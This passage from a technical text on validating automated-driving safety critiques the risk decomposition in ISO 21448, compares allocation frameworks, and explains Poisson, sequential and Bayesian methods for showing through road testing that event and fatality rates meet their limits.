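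Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, tripling P(C|E) has the same effect as tripling P(E|HB). The severity probability is 0.5 in this example, so it can at most double.

Overestimating a probability makes the developer drive further than necessary, whereas underestimating it lets a car pass that injures too many people. Betschinske and colleagues note that the decomposition has no confidence levels for its individual terms. They think this may be acceptable, because the result only refines a threshold and many established benchmarks have no confidence bounds either, though adding them would strengthen the argument. The table suggests more caution, since one probability that is too low by a factor of three more than cancels a safety factor of two. A cautious developer would use the upper end of each plausible range. With 0.3, 0.15 and 0.7 instead of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the limit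 tightens to about one braking per 315,000 km.

### Objections to the formula

Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center examined the annex in detail and found faults beyond the simplifications expected in a textbook example.

The standard uses "acceptance criterion" loosely, for limits on harm as well as limits on behaviour. In the braking example, the limit on harm is 10⁻⁷ per km and the limit on behaviour is 10⁻⁵ per km. If a manufacturer gives a supplier "an acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁵" and the supplier takes it for a limit on harm, the supplier will tolerate 100 times too many injuries.

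The standard also treats the three factors inconsistently. When developers first sort hazards, they judge controllability and severity only as zero or not zero and leave out exposure. Putze and colleagues see this as a step back from ISO 26262, which grades all three, and find no explanation of why it should be enough. The annex, however, uses all three as exact probabilities. The binding clauses they examined do not require developers to quantify risk.

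**Missing conditions.** A correct chain of probabilities conditions each step on everything before it. The last term should be the probability of injury given a collision that followed this behaviour in these circumstances, or P(S|C,E,HB), and not the probability of injury in collisions generally. Speed shows why this matters. Suppose that half of the close-following situations occur in slow traffic and half in fast traffic, with these invented probabilities:

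| Traffic | Driver behind fails to avoid the collision | Collision injures someone |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Fast | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Simple average | 0.10 | 0.5 |

The averages equal the values in the worked example, but nine out of ten collisions happen in fast traffic, so 82% of collisions injure someone, not 50%. The correct limit is about one braking per 164,000 km. Werling and colleagues warn of the same error when several steps depend on a common variable, and recommend using conservative estimates or splitting the scenario into smaller ones.

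The annex derives the limit of one unjustified braking per 100,000 km as if no other behaviour could lead to the harm. But an ADS can also provoke a rear-end collision by stopping in its lane for no reason or by changing lanes too close in front of another car. If the developer gives each of these three behaviours the whole of A_H, the car may cause three times as many injuries as the criterion allows. If unjustified braking gets only half of A_H, its limit is one per 200,000 km.

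**Exposure depends on the system.** The annex treats the three probabilities as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that, for an ADS, even exposure can depend on the system's decisions, such as which route to take. In their example of ice plates falling from a lorry, a system that works only when following another vehicle, or only in traffic jams, will have a lorry in front of it more often than one that drives freely. A preference for motorways also changes how often this happens.

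*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) raises the same problem with an example about brakes. Suppose a fault limits a car to a deceleration of 4 m/s². Engineers can ask how often human drivers need to brake harder than that. An ADS that plans its driving to keep deceleration within 3 m/s² for passengers' comfort will very rarely need more than 4 m/s². That frequency results from the ADS's design, so using it as an input to the design risks a circular argument.

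Betschinske and colleagues are more favourable to the decomposition, rating it as ready for use and applicable to any system without knowledge of its internal structure, provided that the developer checks for neglected dependencies. They disagree with Putze and colleagues less than it seems, because their base case is emergency braking in a car with a human driver. The driver chooses the route, speed and lane, so traffic data on how closely cars follow one another will carry over from one braking system to the next. Once the system makes these choices itself, the objection by Putze and colleagues applies fully, and a probability measured on one version of the software may be wrong for the next.

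### The proposed repair

Putze and colleagues replace the single product with a sum over every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

The four terms are the probabilities that the trigger occurs, that the system responds with the hazardous behaviour, that this behaviour coincides with circumstances in which it can do harm, and that harm follows. A limit on harm of a given severity needs a fifth term, the probability of that severity given the four earlier events.

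The bridge shadow and the mirror-polished tanker from the earlier example show how much the extra conditions matter. The shadow causes one unjustified braking per 500,000 km and the tanker one per 2 million km. Suppose another car is close behind in 20% of the shadow cases but in 80% of the tanker cases, because tankers often travel in dense traffic. Suppose also that one hazardous event in 20 injures someone.

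- Shadow: 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.2 × 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per km.
- Tanker: 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.8 × 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per km.

The tanker causes a quarter as many braking events as the shadow but the same number of injuries. Together they use 25% of the event limit but 40% of the harm limit, so counting braking events alone would understate the harm.

The sum is an upper bound because it can count one injury twice, for instance if the car followed a lorry too closely and then swerved badly when the ice fell. Double counting overstates the risk, which is the safer error. A developer who finds the bound too loose can subtract the overlaps, but this requires estimating more terms.

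The sum can underestimate harm because it includes only combinations that somebody has identified, and triggers that nobody has thought of also cause injuries on the road. A developer would have to reserve part of the budget for these triggers, but the inequality does not determine how much.

The repair also multiplies the work. Each probability depends on the system, so each needs its own evidence or a reason why borrowed data will do. Putze and colleagues left open how to obtain them. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, a talk from September of that year, compared three sources of data:

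| Probability | Traffic data | Proving ground | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger occurs | No | No | No |
| Hazardous behaviour, given the trigger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hazardous event, given the behaviour and trigger | Yes | Largely no | Largely no |
| Harm, given all of these | With reservations | Yes | Yes |
| Severity, given the harm | With reservations | Yes | Yes |

Engineers control the conditions on a proving ground, including whether a second car follows the first. Their tests can therefore show what happens when one does, but little about how often this occurs on the road. Traffic data show how closely people follow one another, but not how a new system reacts to a shadow.

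The first row is the difficult one, because none of the three sources gives the frequency of the trigger, and every other term depends on it. Putze also proposed shorter chains that need fewer estimates, such as one without the hazardous event. The talk ended with open questions, including whether a quantitative risk assessment is possible before deployment and how to handle software updates.

### How BMW's framework divides the budget

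For the first estimates in BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues describe scenarios only by what determines the consequences and leave out what might trigger the behaviour. This keeps the list of scenarios manageable. Rain, for example, makes a late reaction more likely, but in their analysis it does not change what happens once the car has reacted too late, so they consider it only in the later statistical validation.

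They use one formula for short events that demand a reaction and another for behaviour that can go wrong at any time:

injury rate = scenario rate × P(behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

injury rate = share of driving time × behaviour rate × P(collision) × P(injury)

The scenario rate can come from data from customers' cars, the collision probability from simulation or simple approximations, and the injury probability from accident statistics and crash simulations. The first formula fits a missed obstacle and gives a limit per encounter, while the second fits unjustified braking and gives a limit per hour or kilometre.

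Their main example is a traffic-jam system whose lead vehicle steers around a car that has stopped between two lanes. If the system stays in the middle of its lane, it will hit the stopped car. The scenario occurs once in 50 operating hours, a failure to react always ends in a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. Without any reaction, the system would cause one death every 500 hours. If the limit for this scenario is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system may fail to react in at most one of every two million encounters. At an assumed mean speed of 40 km/h, this is one failure per 4 billion km. The limit for unjustified braking in the example above was one per 100,000 km. The two criteria are not the same, but most of the gap arises because unjustified braking is much less likely to cause harm than failing to avoid a stationary car.

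Some scenarios need no requirement. A tree that falls between the car and the vehicle in front would cause about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour if the system never reacted. That is 0.4% of the human rate in the same example, so the developer can accept it. But the limit for faulty automatic lane changes may be so low that no available sensor could meet it, in which case Werling and colleagues advise removing the function. Restricting a system this way can also tighten the criterion, because human drivers may have fewer accidents in the remaining conditions.

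Each scenario starts with a provisional share of the total, and the developer may move shares between scenarios once it is clear how well the system performs. If the developer moves the unused part of the share for lorry scenarios to pedestrian scenarios, the total stays the same but pedestrians face a greater risk.

### The quantitative risk norm

Warg and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE and several vehicle developers, start from the consequences. Their quantitative risk norm divides consequences into classes, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and gives each class its own maximum frequency. It can also include classes without injury, such as dented bodywork or a frightened pedestrian. The developer then sorts all conceivable incidents into types and gives each type a limit. For every class of consequence, the contributions must add up to less than the maximum:

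sum over all incident types of (frequency of the type × share that leads to this consequence) < maximum for this consequence

One of their incident types covers collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h, of which 70% lead to light injuries and 30% to moderate ones. Another covers collisions at 10 to 70 km/h, some of them fatal. The following table uses the 70/30 split, but all its other values are invented. Frequencies are per billion km.

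| Incident type | Limit for the type | Light injury | Moderate or severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision below 10 km/h | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Collision at 10 to 70 km/h | 50 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 150 | 90 | 55 | 5 |
| Maximum in the risk norm | – | 100 | 60 | 6 |

Suppose the developer finds slow collisions harder to prevent than expected and wants to allow 120 instead of 100. Light injuries would then total 104, which is over the maximum, so the developer would have to reduce the faster collisions from 50 to fewer than 40.

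Each limit in the second column becomes a safety goal, with a single budget for all causes, including a broken sensor, a programming error or a network that misclassifies a shadow. If every possible incident belongs to exactly one type, the set of goals is complete by construction, unlike a list of hazardous scenarios, to which another can always be added.

Two of the objections to the formula in ISO 21448 do not apply to the norm. The whole budget cannot be allocated to each of several behaviours, and no goal contains an assumption about exposure. But the developer has to consider exposure when showing that the car meets a goal. A limit of 100 slow collisions per billion km is one per 10 million km, which is too rare to test easily on the road, so someone must still work out how often the car may brake too late or overlook a cyclist. Warg and colleagues accept this and regard the analysis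 of scenarios as part of designing the solution.

The shares in the table also depend on the system. Within the band from 10 to 70 km/h, a car that brakes late will hit people at higher speeds than one that brakes early, and more of them will die. Narrower speed bands reduce this problem. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) uses five bands for collisions with pedestrians. It allows one impact below 10 km/h per 100,000 hours and makes the limit ten times as strict for each higher band, ending at one impact above 40 km/h per billion hours.

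Dividing the time between encounters by the time allowed between impacts gives the highest acceptable probability of an impact per encounter. Krook and colleagues assume that a car meets a pedestrian on the road once per 1,000 hours on urban roads at 50 km/h, and once per 10 million hours on motorways at 100 km/h. For impacts above 40 km/h, the results are:

- Urban road: 1,000 / 1,000,000,000, or one encounter in a million.
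- Motorway: 10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000, or one encounter in 100.

The car is therefore allowed to hit one in every 100 people it meets on the motorway at a speed likely to kill them. This is consistent as an average over all driving, because such encounters are so rare. But it is a poor standard for a driver who has broken down and is walking to an emergency telephone, and it could conflict with ISO's condition that no known scenario may put particular road users at unreasonable risk.

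Warg and colleagues recognise that arithmetic alone cannot settle the allocation. Even if an ADS caused far fewer deaths than human drivers, they write, it would hardly be acceptable to assign all of those deaths to collisions with children because children are harder to avoid. They also expect people to object to a document stating how many deaths and injuries per hour a company allows itself. They reply that existing standards contain such a figure implicitly, where it is harder to examine.

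A developer can also meet the limits by changing how the car drives. In an earlier version of the approach that Krook and colleagues describe, engineers simulate how fast the car would be going when it hit a pedestrian, and lower its permitted speed on any road where such impacts would be too frequent. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, adjust the limits for the car's path planning to the situation while it drives. They simulated a jaywalking pedestrian in front of the car and another vehicle behind it, where braking harder for the pedestrian increases the danger from the vehicle behind, and found that considering several levels of injury was safer.

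Such a system changes the probabilities used to calculate its own event limit. If the car brakes more gently for an uncertain detection when another vehicle is close behind, the driver behind might hit it in 5% of cases instead of 10%. With the other values unchanged, the limit for unjustified braking would then loosen from one per 100,000 km to one per 50,000 km. If a later software version removed the gentler braking, the old limit would apply again, even though the object-detection network had not changed.

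## Testing a rate limit by counting events on the road

An event limit such as one unjustified braking per 100,000 km describes a long-run average, but a test drive produces only a count. The same car may drive 300,000 km without an event in one test and brake for four shadows in the next. To judge a count, the developer needs a model of how much it varies by luck. The braking example in ISO 21448 uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k events over a distance d when the true rate is R:

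P(k events) = e^(−R × d) × (R × d)^k / k!

The expected number of events is R × d. A car with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ per km will have three events on average in 300,000 km. It will have none in 5% of such tests, one in 15%, and more than five in 8%.

### When driving fits the model

As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the model assumes that two events never happen at the same moment, that the expected number of events grows in proportion to the distance driven, and that one event does not make another more or less likely.

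A car that brakes for shadows more often at dusk than at noon does not violate these assumptions in a way that affects the test. The total count still follows the Poisson distribution, and the average rate is the right one if the test routes contain the same mix of conditions as later use. Changes to the car itself matter more. Developers usually update the software during a long test, and the kilometres before an update then belong to a different system. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, name software updates and changing environments as reasons why the assumptions may fail, but still consider the model a useful approximation. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, support the model with the argument that a simple safety subsystem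 without machine learning may determine the overall failure rate, so that retraining the network hardly changes it. They add that retraining also changes which errors the subsystem has to catch, so the argument is only a first approximation.

Violations of the independence assumption are harder to notice. If a test car passes under the same bridge every morning of a sunny week, one weakness in the network can produce several events. Suppose that events come in groups of three. A car exactly at the limit then has one group per 300,000 km on average, and it will complete 300,000 km without an event 37% of the time instead of 5%. The developer would have to drive 900,000 km to bring this probability back to 5%, but cannot detect the grouping from an event-free log.

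### The event-free distance

The shortest test passes the car only if no event occurs. For k = 0 the Poisson formula reduces to e^(−R × d), the probability that a car with rate R passes by luck. The developer chooses the distance τ at which this probability equals the significance α for a car exactly at the limit. A worse car is even less likely to pass. Setting e^(−R × τ) = α and solving for τ gives:

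τ = −ln(α) / R

For a limit of 10⁻⁵ per km and 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3.0, so the car must drive about 300,000 km without an event. At a mean speed of 50 km/h, that takes 6,000 hours, or 75 days for ten cars each driving eight hours a day.

The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level: it is 69,000 km at 50%, 100,000 km at 63%, and 461,000 km at 99%. ISO 21448 does not prescribe a level. Betschinske and colleagues put the confidence in the standard's example at 67% and calculate that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance, but that factor is relative to 63% confidence, at which the test distance is the inverse of the limit. They warn that lowering the confidence without a good reason could look like negligence.

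A confidence of 95% means that a car exactly at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that has passed meets the limit. If a company tests 20 designs that are all exactly at the limit, one will pass on average, and every design the company then releases will have passed by luck.

### The developer's risk

The significance level protects the public by limiting the chance that a car above the permitted rate passes. The developer also has to consider the chance that a car below that rate fails. A car with half the permitted rate has an average of 1.5 events in 300,000 km, and only a 22% chance of completing that distance without one. Even a car with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about one test in four.

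The developer can reduce this risk by running a longer test and allowing some events. The distance must be long enough that a car with an event rate at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The last column of the table shows how many times lower than the limit a car's event rate must be for it to have a 90% chance of passing.

| Events allowed | Test distance | Car with half the permitted rate passes | Car with a tenth of it passes | Margin for a 90% chance of passing |
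|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 km | 22% | 74% | 28 times |
| 1 | 474,000 km | 31% | 92% | 9 times |
| 2 | 630,000 km | 39% | 97% | 6 times |
| 10 | 1,700,000 km | 77% | over 99.9% | 2.4 times |

The event-free test requires the least driving, but it suits only a developer whose car is far better than required. Allowing two events instead of one adds 156,000 km and reduces the necessary margin from a factor of nine to a factor of six. A developer whose car is only slightly better than the limit will need millions of kilometres to prove it.

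### Why a failed test cannot continue

Suppose the developer has planned the event-free test and the car brakes for a shadow at 200,000 km. Extending the test to 474,000 km, where the table allows one event, would raise the true significance level from 5% to 7.6%, because a car exactly at the limit would then have two ways to pass. It has a 5% chance of no event in the first 300,000 km, and a further 2.6% chance of exactly one event in that distance and none in the next 174,000 km. A second extension, to 630,000 km with two events allowed, raises the level to 9.4%. If the developer is willing to extend the test indefinitely, a car exactly at the limit will eventually pass.

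The 474,000 km test is valid only if the developer chose it before testing began. A developer who wants both options can plan for them by allotting half of the permitted 5% to each. The car then passes if it has no events in 369,000 km, or at most one in 557,000 km.

Starting again from zero does not fully solve the problem either. In the procedure Betschinske and colleagues describe, a developer whose car fails may have to modify the system and begin a new test, depending on how severe the event could have been. A car at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so if the modifications do not improve it, it has a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14. An assessor should therefore ask how many tests came before the successful one.

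### Tests that may stop early

Sequential tests let the developer check the result at any time. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines them generally as tests in which the probability of ever wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis stays below α, regardless of how one decides when to stop. In a road test, the null hypothesis is that the car is too dangerous, so a wrong rejection means passing an unsafe car.

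The best-known version is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s. The developer names the limit R₀ and a lower rate R₁ that the car might really have, and calculates after every kilometre how many times more likely the record so far would be at R₁ than at R₀:

evidence ratio = (R₁ / R₀)^k × e^((R₀ − R₁) × d)

The ratio rises steadily while the car drives without an event and drops at each event. For a car at the limit or worse, the ratio's expected value never exceeds one, so the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer may therefore stop the test and pass the car as soon as the ratio reaches 20. Wald's own boundary for passing is slightly below 20 and keeps to the 5% only approximately. A second boundary, below one, ends tests that the car is unlikely to pass. If the developer gives up when the ratio falls to 0.2, a car whose true rate is R₁ will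 fail at most 20% of the time.

The next table applies these two boundaries to a limit of 10⁻⁵ per km and a hoped-for rate of a tenth of that.

| Events so far | Fail if the latest event came before | Pass if no further event before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 333,000 km |
| 1 | 77,000 km | 589,000 km |
| 2 | 333,000 km | 845,000 km |
| 3 | 589,000 km | 1,100,000 km |

Each pass distance is longer than in the fixed test with the same number of events because the results can be checked at any time. No rule can avoid this increase entirely. A car at the limit drives 250,000 km without an event 8% of the time, so a rule that passed it there would exceed the promised 5% error rate. Betschinske and colleagues likewise see the main benefit in the freedom to stop, not in a shorter minimum distance. A car that has an early event by bad luck can continue the test without discarding its record, and a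 bad car usually fails long before 300,000 km.

As long as R₁ is below the limit, it affects only the length of the test. If the developer hopes for half the permitted rate, the car must drive 599,000 km without an event. If the hoped-for rate is only 10% below the limit, it must drive 3 million km. Betschinske and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems that compared the limit with a worse rate. This shortened the tests, but an unacceptable system could pass with a probability greater than α.

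Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from an ordinary fixed test instead. At each step they calculate how likely the full test is to end in a rejection if the starting hypothesis is true for all the data still to come, and they stop once that probability is high enough. For example, a developer could plan a test of 841,000 km with at most two events, which a car at the limit passes 1% of the time. The developer stops early when a car at the limit would have a 20% chance of finishing the test with no more than two events in total. The chance of passing a car at or above the limit is then at most 1% divided by 20%, or 5%. The car passes after 413,000 km with no events, 541,000 km with one or 680,000 km with two. Compared with the table above, this method requires more distance with no events and less with one or two.

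### From braking to deaths

The formula for the event-free distance works for any kind of event, including deaths. At the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and 95% confidence, it requires 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion km at 50 km/h. The ten cars that could test the braking limit in 75 days would need about a thousand years. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 1,000 hours a year, would need 20 years. The test would also be too dangerous to run on cars that might fail it, because cars exactly at the limit would cause three deaths on average over that distance.

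*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, made this argument famous for automated cars. It used the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving). To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. Driving day and night at 25 mph, 100 cars would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

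That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate to within 20%, and how far it would have to drive to show that it is better than human drivers if its true rate is 20% lower. For the second calculation, they required an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement.

| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
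|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the benchmark, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Their fleet would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. If the true improvement is 5%, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. The closer two rates are, the more events it takes to tell them apart, as with the car that is only slightly better than its braking limit.

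Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that tested for decades would be compared with an outdated rate. They conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, along with rules that adapt as evidence accumulates.

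The distances follow from the mathematics, but the time needed to drive them depends on the assumed fleet of 100 cars, which was larger than any known fleet in 2016. A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in five months, but it would do so after the decision to release, with passengers on board and probably with several versions of the software. The argument is therefore stronger against proving a low death rate before launch than against measuring it afterwards.

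The problem of demonstrating very low failure rates by testing predates automated cars. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1993 article by Littlewood and Strigini on the general limits of testing software that must be extremely dependable. In BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues call the problem the "approval trap": a company builds the car first, treats it as a black box and then finds that it would need a large fleet and many years to show that the car is safe. Driver-assistance systems avoid this problem because their limits are looser. For example, demonstrating the lane-keeping limit of one failure per 1,000 hours takes only 3,000 hours without a failure.

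### Starting from what is already known

All these calculations ignore anything known about the car before the test. In Bayesian estimation, the assessor expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the test result. This gives the probability that the rate is below the limit, which is what most people wrongly think a confidence level means.

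For Poisson events the gamma distribution is a convenient prior, because its two parameters behave like a number of events a and a distance b that the assessor has already seen. After k events in d kilometres, the parameters become a + k and b + d. Three choices of prior lead to very different tests for a limit of 10⁻⁵ per km, if the assessor wants to be 95% sure and no event occurs:

- A flat prior (a = 1, b = 0) treats all rates as equally plausible. The car must drive 300,000 km, exactly as in the event-free test.
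- Jeffreys' prior (a = 0.5, b = 0), which statisticians often use when they have no information, needs 192,000 km.
- A prior that credits the car with 200,000 event-free kilometres by its predecessor (a = 1, b = 200,000) needs only 100,000 km.

Betschinske and colleagues object to using Jeffreys' prior to reduce the amount of testing required. Jeffreys' prior puts more weight on rates near zero than a flat prior does, so the conclusion that the rate is low comes partly from the prior rather than the test. They recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method of turning other knowledge into a prior distribution.

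The third prior can be more misleading. If the new software's event rate is exactly at the limit, it has a 37% chance of driving the remaining 100,000 km without an event, and the assessor will then be 95% sure, wrongly, that the rate is below the limit. Betschinske and colleagues point out that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour considerably, so a predecessor's record may not be representative.

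Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian assessor may stop whenever the result looks good. The posterior probability that the car meets the limit depends only on the prior and the data, not on when the assessor planned to stop. But with a flat prior, an assessor who keeps driving until that probability reaches 95% is running the endlessly extended test described above, which a car at the limit eventually passes. If the aim is to limit how often bad cars pass, the stopping rule matters whether the test is Bayesian or frequentist.

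### Assuming the worst defensible prior

An assessor may have good reasons to be 90% sure that a car meets its design goal, but cannot justify the exact shape of a complete prior distribution over all possible event rates. When a test produces many events, this shape has little effect on the result. With few events or none, Zhao and colleagues warn, the result may depend on assumptions the assessor made only for mathematical convenience.

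Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only the part of the prior they can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version to cars that needs three numbers: a design goal ε, the prior probability θ that the car meets it, and a lower bound on any real car's rate. Infinitely many priors fit these numbers. The method finds the one that gives the lowest probability, after the test, that the car meets the limit, and reports that probability.

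If no event has occurred, this worst prior has a simple form. It places the probability θ exactly at the design goal, the highest rate that still counts as meeting it. The rest it places just above the limit, where a bad car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. To reach a final probability c, the car must drive this distance without an event:

distance = ln[ c / (1 − c) × (1 − θ) / θ ] / (R − ε)

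This example uses the braking limit of 10⁻⁵ per km, a design goal 100 times as strict, and a required final probability of 95%. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 75,000 km of testing. One who is 50% sure needs 297,000 km, about the same as in the ordinary test, and one who is only 10% sure needs 519,000 km. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test at all, which shows how much the result depends on the justification for θ.

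Zhao and colleagues repeated the RAND calculation in this way, with a design goal 100 times better than human drivers. RAND requires 275 million miles without a death. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the system meets the goal, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure. An assessor with weak evidence before the test therefore cannot use the method to reduce the miles required.

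The confidence could come from simulation, from verifying the simple subsystems that stop the car, or from the share of similar systems once believed free of safety faults that turned out to be so. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one of the method's developers argues that this starting point is more realistic than RAND's, because nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions that support some confidence before it drives. That is a fair criticism of RAND's framing, but 90% confidence in a rate 100 times better than human drivers' is a very strong claim for a system built around learned functions. Zhao and colleagues concede that finding suitable priors for automated vehicles remains an open problem.

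The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the design goal, however far the car drives without an event, because the assessor gave no reason to expect anything better.

### What a single failure costs

A single event changes the worst prior. The assessor has said that a car that meets its goal has a rate between the floor and the goal. After an event, a sceptic can assume that such a car's rate is at the floor, where an event is almost impossible, so the event is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet its goal. In the braking example, with a floor of one event per billion km and 90% initial confidence, one event raises the necessary distance from 75,000 km to about a million km. The ordinary test that allows one event needs 474,000 km.

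Zhao and colleagues consider a company that justified a claim by driving without a death, then has one, attributes it to bad luck and asks to continue testing. As the earlier record grows, the additional distance needed to restore the same claim approaches one divided by the design goal, about 9.2 billion miles.

Even this can be too optimistic if the records lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that checks each movement planned by the driving software and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when the plan was safe (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous plan (a false negative). A log may record both as failures without distinguishing between them.

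Sorting these events is hard because when the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented one. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on the model used. Salako and Muhammad assume that analysts sort the events correctly and examine the consequences of losing that information afterwards.

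The unit of exposure is the classification, meaning a single decision by the monitor, rather than the kilometre. Before seeing any operational data, the assessor is 90% sure that the probability of an error is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per classification, and wants to be 95% sure of a chosen upper bound on that probability. As long as the monitor makes no errors, it doesn't matter whether the log distinguishes the two kinds of error.

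Then the monitor fails once, after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications. How many more it must get right depends on what the assessor knows:

- An assessor who ignores the difference between the two kinds of failure needs on the order of 10¹⁰ further classifications without an error.
- An assessor who knows which kind occurred, and can justify a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for the probability of each kind, needs about 10¹³.
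- An assessor who knows which kind occurred but can justify a floor only for the two kinds together can never regain the lost confidence, however long the monitor runs without another error.

The last result follows from the same reasoning as the braking example, although it looks absurd. Without a separate floor for each kind of error, a sceptic can assume that a good monitor never makes this kind. Under that assumption, a single such error proves that the monitor is not good, however well it performs afterwards.

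If the monitor makes ten decisions a second, 10¹³ classifications take 278 million hours and 10¹⁰ take 278,000. This conversion only gives a sense of scale, because Salako and Muhammad do not link classifications to distance or injuries and describe their targets as illustrative. The number of classifications required is so high partly because the assessor wants to restore an extreme claim, in which the upper bound after 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications is less than 1% above the design goal. In other cases too, an assessor who leaves out the type of failure can reach a much more optimistic conclusion while believing the method to be conservative. If the types are missing from the log, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest confidence.

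They also tested the assumption of independence, which is doubtful for a monitor that evaluates almost the same scene many times a second. They modelled an assessor who had some doubt about independence and saw the monitor run without a failure. The assessor's confidence rose at first, as in the simpler model, but after a long enough run it began to fall and eventually approached zero. A very long run without failures can come from a reliable monitor or from an unreliable one in conditions that stayed easy throughout, and more driving in the same conditions cannot show which it is.

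## Estimating the rate across the operational design domain

The Poisson test gives the right average rate only if the test routes contain the same mix of conditions as later use, and future customers may drive in low sun more often than the test fleet did. Developers therefore estimate a separate rate for each condition and weight it by how common that condition is:

total rate = sum over all conditions of (share of driving × rate in that condition)

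The next table applies this to one car with invented rates of unjustified braking and three different mixes of driving.

| Condition | Events per km | Expected use | Use with more low sun | Test route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 80% | 75% | 84% |
| Rain | 10⁻⁵ | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Low sun | 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Total rate per km | – | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

In expected use, the car's event rate stays below the limit of 10⁻⁵ per km, although 62% of its events happen in the 5% of driving with low sun. If customers drove twice as much in low sun, the car would exceed the limit. On the test route, its event rate appears to be less than half the limit. It would have a 29% chance of completing the 300,000 km test there without an event, compared with 2% on roads with twice the expected share of low-sun driving.

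For a rate per kilometre, each condition's share must be a share of distance. If low sun coincides with rush-hour traffic that halves the average speed, 10% of driving hours is about 5% of the distance. Each kilometre must also belong to exactly one condition, so low sun on a wet road needs its own row.

### Uncertain shares and uncertain rates

Nobody knows the rates in the table exactly. Suppose the developer has estimated them from one event in 500,000 km of dry driving, two in 200,000 km of rain and ten in 100,000 km of low sun. For k events in d kilometres, the standard error of the rate (the typical size of the error due to luck) is about √k / d. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add:

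standard error of the total = √[ sum of (share × √k / d)² ]

This gives a standard error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for an estimate of 8.1 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is below the limit, but its 95% upper bound of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ is above it, so the developer has not yet shown that the car's true rate is below the limit. The bound is approximate because there are so few events.

The shares can also be wrong. Each percentage point of driving that moves from dry to low sun adds about 10⁻⁶ to the total, so the car reaches the limit at just under 7% low sun. Errors in a share and its rate also multiply. If low sun makes up 7% of driving and its true rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, its contribution alone is 1.05 × 10⁻⁵, which exceeds the limit. With only one of the two errors, that contribution would stay below the limit. A cautious developer multiplies an upper bound for the share by an upper bound for the rate. If each bound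 holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold with at least 95% confidence.

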